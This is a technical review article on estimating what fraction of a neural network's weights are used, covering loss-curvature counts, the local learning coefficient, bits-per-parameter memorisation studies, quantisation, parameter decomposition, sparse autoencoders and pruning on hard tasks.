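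The levelling-off also depends on the tolerance. At strict tolerances, the recovery rank kept growing beyond the teacher's width, probably because many slightly curved directions then matter.

Matveev and colleagues got a different result when they trained five networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each network had two hidden layers of between 32 and 160 units each, and the networks ranged from 26,506 to 152,970 weights. The recovery rank was a small share of the number of weights at every width, but it grew roughly in proportion to that number and did not level off. The researchers interpret this as a sign that extra width was still adding useful directions.

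That interpretation seems doubtful, since accuracy on new images rose only from 96.7 per cent with 64 units per layer to 96.9 per cent with 160. The added directions may have duplicated the function of existing ones, which could also explain why Schoots and colleagues found larger cores in wider digit networks. The test was also lenient, requiring at most 92 per cent accuracy, about what a linear classifier achieves on these images with only 7,850 weights. Each width had only one training run.

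The choice of inputs also limits the count, because the behavioural curvature matrix can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than the test has output numbers. If a test of a billion-weight network produced 1,000 output numbers, at least 999,999,000 directions would look free, even if all of them were necessary for other inputs.

Two networks can also compute the same function but have different curvature. Take f = uvx, again with an average x² of 1. With u = v = 1, the non-zero eigenvalue is u² + v² = 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the function is the same but the eigenvalue is 100.01. If a is 1, MacKay's formula gives 0.67 parameters for the first version and 0.99 for the second. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the same in both, but any count that depends on their sizes can change, including the recovery rank. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks that represent their functions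 in the same way.

Even a reliable recovery rank of 100 would not make the network smaller. In a student with 20 hidden units and 430 weights, each direction is a list of 430 numbers, so storing 100 directions would take 43,000 numbers.

### When curvature misses a weight

Curvature can also be zero in a direction that affects the loss. Let w be the distance of a weight from its trained value, and suppose the loss rises by w⁴. The curvature of the loss is then 12w², which is zero at the trained value, so the methods above would count the weight as free. But moving the weight by 1 raises the loss by 1, as much as if the loss rose by w².

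Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, avoid this problem by measuring volume. They consider all the settings of the weights near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than a tolerance ε, and ask how fast the volume of this region shrinks as ε does. Leaving out a logarithmic factor that some networks require, the volume is proportional to

ε^λ

for small ε, and λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight, the volume is just the length of the acceptable range.

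| Loss near the minimum | Acceptable range | Range when ε is 16 times smaller | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | A quarter as long | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | Half as long | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | Everything | Unchanged | 0 |

If a network has d weights and the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is d/2, so 2λ gives an effective number of parameters. A single weight w counts as one parameter if the loss is w², half a parameter if the loss is w⁴, and zero if the weight is idle. The model (w₁ + w₂)x has two weights but only one effective parameter, because its output depends only on their sum. Halving an already small loss tolerance requires λ more bits to specify the weights.

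*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a larger example, in which a model compresses six features into two numbers and reconstructs them. It has 18 parameters, two coordinates and a bias for each feature. When the model represents five of the features as the corners of a pentagon, λ is 7, equivalent to 14 parameters. When it represents all six as a hexagon, λ is 8.5, equivalent to 17. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes the sixth feature's two coordinates and bias, which were free before, and lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048. The only remaining freedom is rotating the whole hexagon, which doesn't change the output.

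Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights with random noise, while the loss and an added pull both draw them back towards their trained values. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while disturbed − loss at the trained values),

where n is the number of training examples and β is 1/ln n. The noise is scaled so that a weight moves further where the loss is flatter. For a loss of ½hw² and a very weak pull, the average rise is 1/(2nβ), which gives λ = 1/2 however large or small h is. For w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

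The pull affects the result. If its strength is g, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × nβh/(nβh + g).

This is half of MacKay's term, with nβh in place of k and g in place of a. The estimated coefficient therefore also depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and a strong pull can hide shallow directions.

Lau and colleagues checked their method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them. The true coefficients for these networks are known, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters. No true value is known for ResNet18, an image classifier, so the researchers only compared training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each previous step) all produced lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images.

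In language models, researchers have mainly used the coefficient to study how training proceeds. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates it for copies of a model saved during training, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) develops more specific versions to study attention heads. According to Lau and colleagues, the estimates can show when a transformer develops in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, describes the coefficient jumping suddenly when new internal structures form, but notes that most of this work involves fairly small networks and that its validation is preliminary.

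These results don't give a used fraction for language models. The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. Even for a fully trained transformer, there is no known value to check the estimate against. A percentage calculated by doubling an estimate and dividing it by the number of weights would therefore be hard to trust. Differences between estimates for similar models are more informative.

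### How much information a weight can hold

One can also estimate how many bits of information the weights store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token chosen independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

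A standard compression method can use a model to store a sequence in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the sequence. If a 704-bit sequence then takes only 100 bits, the model has saved 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the training data and tried larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. The true capacity may be higher, since training doesn't necessarily find the best way to store the data.

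In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They trained models on synthetic facts of the form "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C." and found a capacity of two bits per parameter. At that rate, a seven-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

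*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Other set-ups give values outside this range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured a capacity of only 0.78 bits per parameter when another family of transformers memorized random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged.

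| Source | What the weights stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random token sequences | 3.51 on average |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random token sequences | 3.83 on average |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random token sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | At least 2.00 |

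The adapter study shows how easily the counting method can affect the result. A sequence counted only if the adapter brought its length below 704 bits. With the largest dataset, an adapter for the smaller model Qwen2.5-0.5B learned enough about the random tokens in general to shorten new sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. No training sequence got below 704, so the measured capacity was zero. With a smaller dataset, the same kind of adapter had a capacity above zero.

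### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation rounds weights so that each takes fewer bits to store. The capacity results suggest that much of the usual precision is unnecessary. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 bits per weight increased capacity by only 9 per cent, and Allen-Zhu and Li still measured two bits of knowledge per parameter after rounding the weights to 8 bits.

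A weight stored in 2 bits can't hold 3.5 bits of information, so a model filled to capacity with random sequences must lose some of them at that precision. Models trained on ordinary text can be more tolerant of low precision. Morris and colleagues cite work in which language models remained useful with fewer than 2 bits per weight.

Researchers often describe the effect of low precision as a reduction in size. In one formula, which *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) summarises, a model with M weights trained at a precision of P bits performs like a model with

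M × (1 − e^(−P/c))

full-precision weights, where c is a constant that researchers fit to their results. If c were 4, the effective size would be 98 per cent of M at 16 bits, 86 per cent at 8, 63 per cent at 4 and 39 per cent at 2. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same general idea for models trained with very few bits per weight. An effective size of 63 per cent means that the model performs like a smaller one. It doesn't mean that the other 37 per cent of its weights are idle.

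*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that rounding weights after training raised loss more when models had been trained on more data. This held at every model size tested, though with the same amount of data, loss rose less in larger models. If the amount of data is large enough relative to the model's size, or the precision is low enough, further training can make the rounded model worse.

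The paper suggests that models compress more information into their weights as they train on more data, so disturbing the weights does more harm. That is plausible, but the measurements could have another explanation. If we round weights to multiples of s, the average squared error is s²/12, so rounding a weight with curvature h adds about hs²/24 to the loss. Longer training could therefore increase the added loss without putting more information in the weights, either by making the loss more sharply curved or by making some weights so large that the rounding steps had to be coarser. The pruning results are also inconclusive, since longer training did not consistently make models harder to prune.

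### Why a bit count is not a share of weights

Dividing the bits used per weight by the bits available does not give the fraction of weights a network uses, because the result depends on the number format. It is 3.51/16, or 22 per cent, for 16-bit weights and 3.83/32, or 12 per cent, for 32-bit weights. Copying a 16-bit network into a 32-bit format would therefore nearly halve the result without changing anything the network does.

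An average also doesn't show where the information is. An average of 3.5 bits per weight could mean that every weight holds 3.5 bits, or that 22 per cent of the weights hold 16 bits each and the rest hold none. Pruning could remove most of the weights without loss in the second case but not in the first.

Capacity also differs from what a model has stored. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with ordinary text and found that, once the text exceeded what a model could memorise, the model stored less about individual passages and relied more on patterns shared across many of them. A weight that helps with such a pattern may be in constant use but add little to the number of memorised bits.

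Even a weight that holds very little information can be essential. In the small network that determines whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, all nine weights are 0, 1, −1 or −2, so two bits are enough to store each one. But setting any of the seven non-zero weights to zero makes the network give a wrong answer.

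## Splitting the weights into components and counting those in use

A single weight may be essential for several unrelated reasons. A network usually has to handle far more patterns than it has neurons, and it can do so by having many patterns share the same neurons and weights, which researchers call superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger and sparser one whose computations are not tangled together. If so, nearly every weight could be in use on every input, even when the network is doing only a few things.

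### One matrix, two jobs

Suppose a matrix turns inputs x₁ and x₂ into outputs 3x₁ − x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂. Inputs 1 and 1 give outputs 2 and 4, and inputs 1 and −1 give outputs 4 and 2. If no other inputs occur, the matrix uses all four of its weights every time, and setting any of them to zero gives a wrong output in both cases.

But the same matrix is the sum of two simpler components. The first computes x₁ + x₂ and adds it once to the first output and twice to the second. The second computes x₁ − x₂ and adds it twice to the first output and once to the second. For inputs 1 and 1, x₁ − x₂ is zero, so only the first component affects the outputs. For inputs 1 and −1, x₁ + x₂ is zero, so only the second does. On each of these inputs, the network therefore uses all of the weights but only half of the components.

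Each piece is a rank-one matrix, UVᵀ, which multiplies the pattern U by how well the input matches the pattern V. A matrix can be split into such pieces in many ways. We could also have put the two weights on x₁ in one piece and the two on x₂ in the other, but then both inputs would need both pieces. Parameter decomposition searches for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

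A matrix can have more useful pieces than rows. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a toy network that compresses five rarely active inputs into two numbers, then reconstructs all five. Decomposition splits the network's first matrix, which has ten weights, into five pieces, one for each input. A later matrix, which just passes on the two numbers, splits into two pieces that are always active.

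### Learning the pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents, and find them by training. The main steps are:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ, where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. Training keeps Δ small.
2. Train a second network to predict a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. This is its causal importance. A value of 0 means that the model should work without the subcomponent at that position, and 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay.
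3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, it can be present, absent or anything in between.
4. Run the model with these altered matrices and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. Training keeps this low.
5. Add a penalty that grows with the values of g. Without it, training could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

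The values of r determine how hard the test is. They can be random, or an optimisation procedure can choose them to do as much damage as possible, which is called adversarial removal.

The model must work with any combination of the unneeded subcomponents present, because the simpler test of removing them all at once is too easy to pass. Someone could make a separate matrix for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone, and add one more so that the matrices sum to the original weights. Every example would then need exactly one subcomponent, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the network. It would fail the stricter test because the matrices would interfere with one another.

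This requirement also means that both members of a cancelling pair count as needed. But if two subcomponents are duplicates and either is enough, the penalty favours setting the importance of one to zero. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a toy network they had trained to do the same copying task in each of two attention layers, so either layer could do it alone. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. The number of needed subcomponents can therefore be too low when a network has backups.

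### From attribution to adversarial removal

The method has gone through three versions. In the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (Braun and colleagues, 2025), each component was as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components would have taken as much memory as 10,000 networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out two further problems with this version. First, it estimated importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component. Second, researchers had to choose in advance how many components each input would use, and the method worked only for a narrow range of choices. That number is much of what an estimate of the used fraction is meant to find.

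The stochastic version uses rank-one subcomponents and random removal instead. A subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks its developers tried, including two the older method hardly worked on.

The adversarial version, from 2026, adds adversarial removal and a penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need. The penalty is included because unrelated pieces can add up to a rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a theoretical network that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 units. The circuits come in groups of eight, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. The same weights can therefore be split into 64 subcomponents or eight, and without the penalty nothing in the method favors 64.

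### About 10,000 subcomponents in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to their language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 matrices, six in each of its four layers, and allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 of these were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The average token position needed 205, or 2.1 per cent of those alive.

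| Layer | Allowed | Alive | Needed per position | Share of those alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

A subcomponent counts as alive here if it is active at least once per million tokens. The share of allowed subcomponents that are alive is a poor measure of the model, because it depends on how many the researchers choose to allow. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many allowed, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time, which is about 35 per cent of the smallest allowance and 4 per cent of the largest. The steady number alive is better evidence that the method is measuring something about the model.

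The subcomponents themselves may differ between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the best-matching patterns from two full decompositions of this model, started from different random values, had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. Part of this difference is harmless, because a mechanism that requires two or more rank-one pieces can be split in many equally good ways.

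### What the model loses

Keeping only the needed subcomponents makes the model's predictions worse. The table shows the loss for several ways of running the decomposed model, all without the leftover Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss in nats | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
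| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, each reduced by a random amount within its limit | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents per position are those with an importance above 0, so the corresponding loss is 2.94, which is 0.23 nats higher than the original. The loss rose by about the same amount when SparseGPT removed half the weights of Llama 2 13B. With a tolerance of 0.05 nats, 205 subcomponents are too few, and these results don't show how many would be enough.

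Adversarial removal does far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. The search could reduce each subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance allowed, so most of the damage came from reducing parts that the method had classed as unneeded.

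Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to withstand stronger attacks than it does, but they don't think it should withstand every attack, because a determined attacker can combine many tiny side effects that would otherwise almost never occur together. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough. The results support the claim that the model can do without most subcomponents at a given position if we remove them at random and accept some loss, but they don't show that those subcomponents have no effect.

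### What the 2.1 per cent covers

The 24 matrices contain 28.3 million weights. The other 38.6 million, or 58 per cent of the model, are in the table of token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose this table, so their result does not cover most of the model's weights.

The 2.1 per cent is a share of subcomponents, and each subcomponent can involve every weight in its matrix. To compare subcomponents with weights, we can count the numbers needed to write each one down, which is 1,536 in an attention matrix and 3,840 in a block of neurons. The 205 subcomponents needed at an average position take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1 to 3 per cent of the 28.3 million weights in the 24 matrices. All 9,972 alive subcomponents take between 15 and 38 million, so describing them may take more numbers than the original matrices contain.

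Each matrix has at most 768 independent directions, for a total of 18,432, so the 9,972 living subcomponents can cover at most 54 per cent of them. In the second layer, the limit is 18 per cent. These limits are closer than the 2.1 per cent figure to the fraction used over all text, but they too hold only if we accept some rise in loss.

The penalties also affect all of these counts. If researchers increase the penalty on the number of needed subcomponents, training tends to find fewer of them, with a higher loss. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one.

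### Smaller targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a way to decompose only what a model uses for a chosen kind of text. A few subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions on that text by themselves, while a catch-all matrix supplies whatever they leave out on all other text.

They tried this on the same small language model with CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This decomposition took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full one and found 1,638 subcomponents, of which an average of about 90 were active at each position. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. The divergence was at least 2 nats on every other language they tested, including English, so the subcomponents were roughly sufficient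 for CSS but not for the other languages. Many of them were also active on other text, however, so deleting them all would also damage the model's performance there.

The count for the same inputs can depend on the text used to decompose the model. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model for just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 subcomponents. In the full decomposition, the same two prompts activate 1,708, about 22 times as many. One reason for the difference is that subcomponents that always act together on the chosen text can merge into one, even if they have separate functions on other text.

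Some evidence suggests that these pieces correspond to real mechanisms. In a larger model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the patterns written by subcomponents specific to each prompt. The edited model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", the reverse of the usual abbreviations, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised the decomposition for such a swap.

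Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99 per cent reduction in size. They warn against comparing this with pruning, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still works, spreading its attention evenly over the text. We can also infer very little from two sentences about what the model needs for other text.

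The adversarial method has not yet worked well on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four passages on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The language model was right 37 per cent of the time for the adversarial method's components on GPT-2 small, but only 20 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent on Qwen-3-8B. For components from their own method, which ties each component to a feature of the activations, the figures were 68, 62 and 57 per cent.

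Cao and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, so better settings might improve its results. But Yan, Huang and colleagues also found, in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), that the method's original form did not reproduce the model's predictions closely enough for their comparisons.

The newer methods don't yet provide a used fraction for large models either. Cao and colleagues set the average number of active components per token to 32 before training. The Qwen matrix has 36,864 components, so about 0.09 per cent are active at a time, but this percentage follows from their choice of 32 and doesn't measure how much of the matrix is used. They also left out the training terms that make components withstand removal in different combinations, because these terms had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

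### Features that fire and features that matter

Sparse autoencoders split up activations instead of weights. An autoencoder approximates a model's activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Transcoders use features in a similar way.

Suppose x consists of two numbers, and the rest of the model uses only the first. An autoencoder has three features, of which one points along the first number, one points along the second, and one never fires. Two of the three features are active, but only the first affects the output. Counting the active features gives 67 per cent, while counting those that affect the output gives 33 per cent.

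A dead feature, one that never fires, is part of the autoencoder, which researchers train separately from the model. It suggests that they gave the autoencoder more features than it could use or tested it on too little text. It doesn't mean that any weight in the model is idle.

A feature may also fire without affecting the output, because later layers don't use its direction or because other parts of the network suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same distinction for their subcomponents, which can respond strongly to the activations at their own layer and still have low causal importance. They expect superposition to produce many such responses.

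To find out whether a feature matters, a researcher subtracts its contribution, f × d, from the original activations and measures the change in the model's predictions. The subtraction should start from the original activations, not the autoencoder's approximation, because the approximation has errors of its own. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a case in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. The loss was then no better than GPT-4 had achieved after 10 per cent of its training, so the features were missing a large part of what the model used.

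The number of features that are alive also depends heavily on the size of the autoencoder or transcoder. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on their small model, the number alive rose roughly in proportion, mostly because the larger transcoders split broad features into narrower ones. Researchers could therefore report about eight times as many features in use for the same model by training a larger transcoder.

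A set of features can reproduce a model's behaviour while misrepresenting how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that performs logical operations, where transcoders spanning several layers could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. A count based on such a transcoder would omit the intermediate steps, even though the model uses them.

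### Models trained with few weights

Another way to reduce superposition is to train a model with very few connections. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained these models on Python code to study simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark.

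For each of 20 tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and the non-zero weights that connect them. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 nats on the task, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on Python code.

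The search therefore tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit, and the model did much worse.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has started, another records which mark started it, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the quotation. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so 32 of them are not used for this task. Those 32 may well matter for other text, so we can't estimate how much of the whole model is in use from the size of one circuit.

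Another circuit led to a correct prediction about the full model. The circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should become too weak in a long list. The full sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues chose the share of one weight in 1,000 themselves and made the models wider to compensate, so their work doesn't show that ordinary models need only that share. They estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Many neurons in the sparse models also died during training.

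Drori (2026) repeated the main results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches those computations.

A circuit can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose, for example, that a model answers yes if 2u₁ + u₂ is at least 2.25, where u₁ and u₂ are the activations of two neurons. On the task, both activations are 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no. Yes and no are each the correct answer for half the inputs.

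| What we do | Sum when the answer is yes | Sum when the answer is no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model intact | 3 | 0 | Always right |
| Fix u₂ at its average, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Always right |
| Fix u₁ at its average, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Always answers no |

The model answers yes only if both neurons are active. If u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0, the sum is 2 and the answer is no. By these tests, however, u₁ is both sufficient and necessary, so the circuit consists of u₁ alone and the model seems simply to copy it. The true computation uses twice as many neurons as the circuit, but the task never includes an input on which the two neurons differ.

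## Testing the removed weights on harder and rarer tasks

A test on one task can miss a neuron that matters only for other inputs. Similarly, if researchers remove weights from a network and then test it only on ordinary text, they may not notice that it has lost an ability that ordinary text rarely requires.

### One input in 10,000

Suppose a network needs a certain weight on only one input in 10,000. On those inputs, removing the weight raises the loss by 5 nats, enough to cut the probability of the right token from 90 per cent to 0.6. The average loss then rises by

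5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 nats.

With a tolerance of 0.05 nats for the whole set, a researcher could remove 100 such weights, each needed on different inputs, and report that the network doesn't use them, even though it would now fail on 1 per cent of its inputs.

A random test needs about 30,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that depends on a given one of these weights. Ten such inputs would be enough for a rough estimate of the damage from removing the weight, and the same chance of including at least ten requires about 157,000 inputs.

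The number of tokens needed to detect the rise in average loss also depends on whether the researcher tests both networks on the same text. The loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of perhaps 3 nats. If the researcher tests the intact and pruned networks on separate samples of text, each sample needs about 290 million tokens before the expected rise is twice its standard error. Testing both networks on the same tokens removes most of this variation. If the loss on unaffected tokens shifts by only about 0.01 nats at random, about 42,000 tokens are enough.

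Testing a few inputs that the network can't handle correctly without the removed weight would reveal the damage immediately, but the researcher has to know which inputs to try. Some yeast genes present the same problem because they matter only under a particular stress.

### Small weights and difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that small weights look useless because researchers test pruned models on tasks that are too easy. They claim these weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks require. To test this, they removed the smallest weights from RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned (trained further) for each task, and from Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion weights. They varied difficulty in six ways.

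| What they varied | Easiest | Hardest | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for fine-tuning | All of them | A small share | RoBERTa |
| Answer options per question | 2 | 4 | Vicuna-7B |
| Text supplied with a question | A short extract containing the answer | None | Vicuna-7B |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 5 | 0 | Vicuna-7B |
| Gap between human and model scores | 17.5% | 60.4% | Vicuna-13B |
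| Form of the answer | Multiple choice | Stating a fact | Vicuna-7B |

The gap is the human score minus the model's score, divided by the human score. On the easiest of the three tests in that row, humans scored 95 per cent and Vicuna scored 78.35 per cent, so the gap is 16.65/95, or 17.5 per cent.

In the first four comparisons, Yin and colleagues could remove about 10 to 15 per cent of the weights without much loss on the easier versions. With five worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna's score didn't fall until more than 14 per cent of its weights were removed, but without examples it fell sooner. On some tasks, removing only 10 to 20 per cent of the weights caused a significant drop. The same amount of pruning generally reduced scores more on harder versions. Pruning with SparseGPT and Wanda produced the same pattern, and their advantage over magnitude pruning was greater on easy tasks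 than hard ones.

Yin and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. They compared four ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa:

- Train all the weights.
- Keep the small weights at their existing values and train the rest.
- Remove the small weights and train the rest.
- Remove the small weights, then let them grow back during training.

The first two did better than the last two. Freezing the smallest 90 per cent of the weights caused no loss on three simpler tasks, and neither did freezing up to 70 per cent on three more complex ones. So the existing values of the small weights mattered more than being able to adjust them.

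Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which seems too strong. Fine-tuning on one task provides far less text than the original training did, and the text is far less varied. Other pruned models regained much of their performance, at least as measured by perplexity, after retraining on hundreds of millions of tokens of general text.

### Do hard tasks just have less slack?

Hard tasks could fail first even if small weights held no special knowledge. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 in logits on an easy question and by 0.5 on a hard one. Removing any set of weights that cuts both leads by 1 makes the model fail the hard question and still pass the easy one. Most of the evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that hard tasks fail first, not the claim that small weights hold the knowledge for them.

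Part of the pattern may also come from the scoring. Yin and colleagues divide the drop in a score by the original score, which makes pruning look more harmful on questions with more options. A model that can answer 40 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest scores 70 per cent with two options and 55 per cent with four. If pruning reduces the share it can answer without guessing to 30 per cent, the scores fall to 65 and 47.5 per cent. The relative drop is about 7 per cent with two options and 14 per cent with four, although that share has fallen by the same amount in both cases.

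A better test would compare the damage to hard tasks from removing small weights with the damage from some other change that raises the average loss by the same amount. Yin and colleagues compared pruning with quantisation, which did not show such a steady pattern. But they matched the two methods by compression, and moderate quantisation sometimes improved the scores, so it may have done too little damage for a pattern to appear. They also replaced each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, and the results were more like those from pruning. Since that method doesn't select small weights, this suggests that the pattern isn't specific to removing them.

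The name comes from biology, where it refers to DNA outside the protein-coding genes that turned out to regulate them. It is an analogy about overlooked functions, and neither it nor the experiments help settle how much of the human genome is functional.

### Facts fail before in-context learning

Tasks also differ in what they require from the weights. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared recalling facts from training with using information in the prompt. They used SparseGPT to prune four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. The table shows the share of weights they could remove, in steps of 10 percentage points, before the average score fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value.

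| Task | Test | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied passage | TriviaQA | 50% |
| Find the answer in a supplied passage | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Give the passage's made-up answer instead of the true one | DisentQA | 70% |
| Learn a rule from 32 examples | Linear rule | 60% |
| Learn a rule from 32 examples | Small neural network | 60% |
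| Learn a rule from 32 examples | Decision tree | 70% |

In the last three tests, each example was four whole numbers and a label, and the model had to label a new set of numbers. Jin and colleagues generated a new rule for each of 2,048 prompts, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

Average loss was a poor guide to these limits. At 40 per cent sparsity, the loss of the two OPT models had risen by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats, but the average TriviaQA score without a passage had already fallen by more than the tolerance. At 60 per cent, the loss of the four models had risen by 0.11 to 0.42 nats, but they could still learn the rules about as well as before.

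Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same difference, so the loss of facts is not just a side effect of how SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove. Replacing OPT-30B with OPT-13B reduced fact recall by more than 5 per cent, while even a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5 per cent of OPT-30B when given the passage. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights needed for facts grows with the number of facts, whereas many kinds of in-context learning may use the same mechanism.

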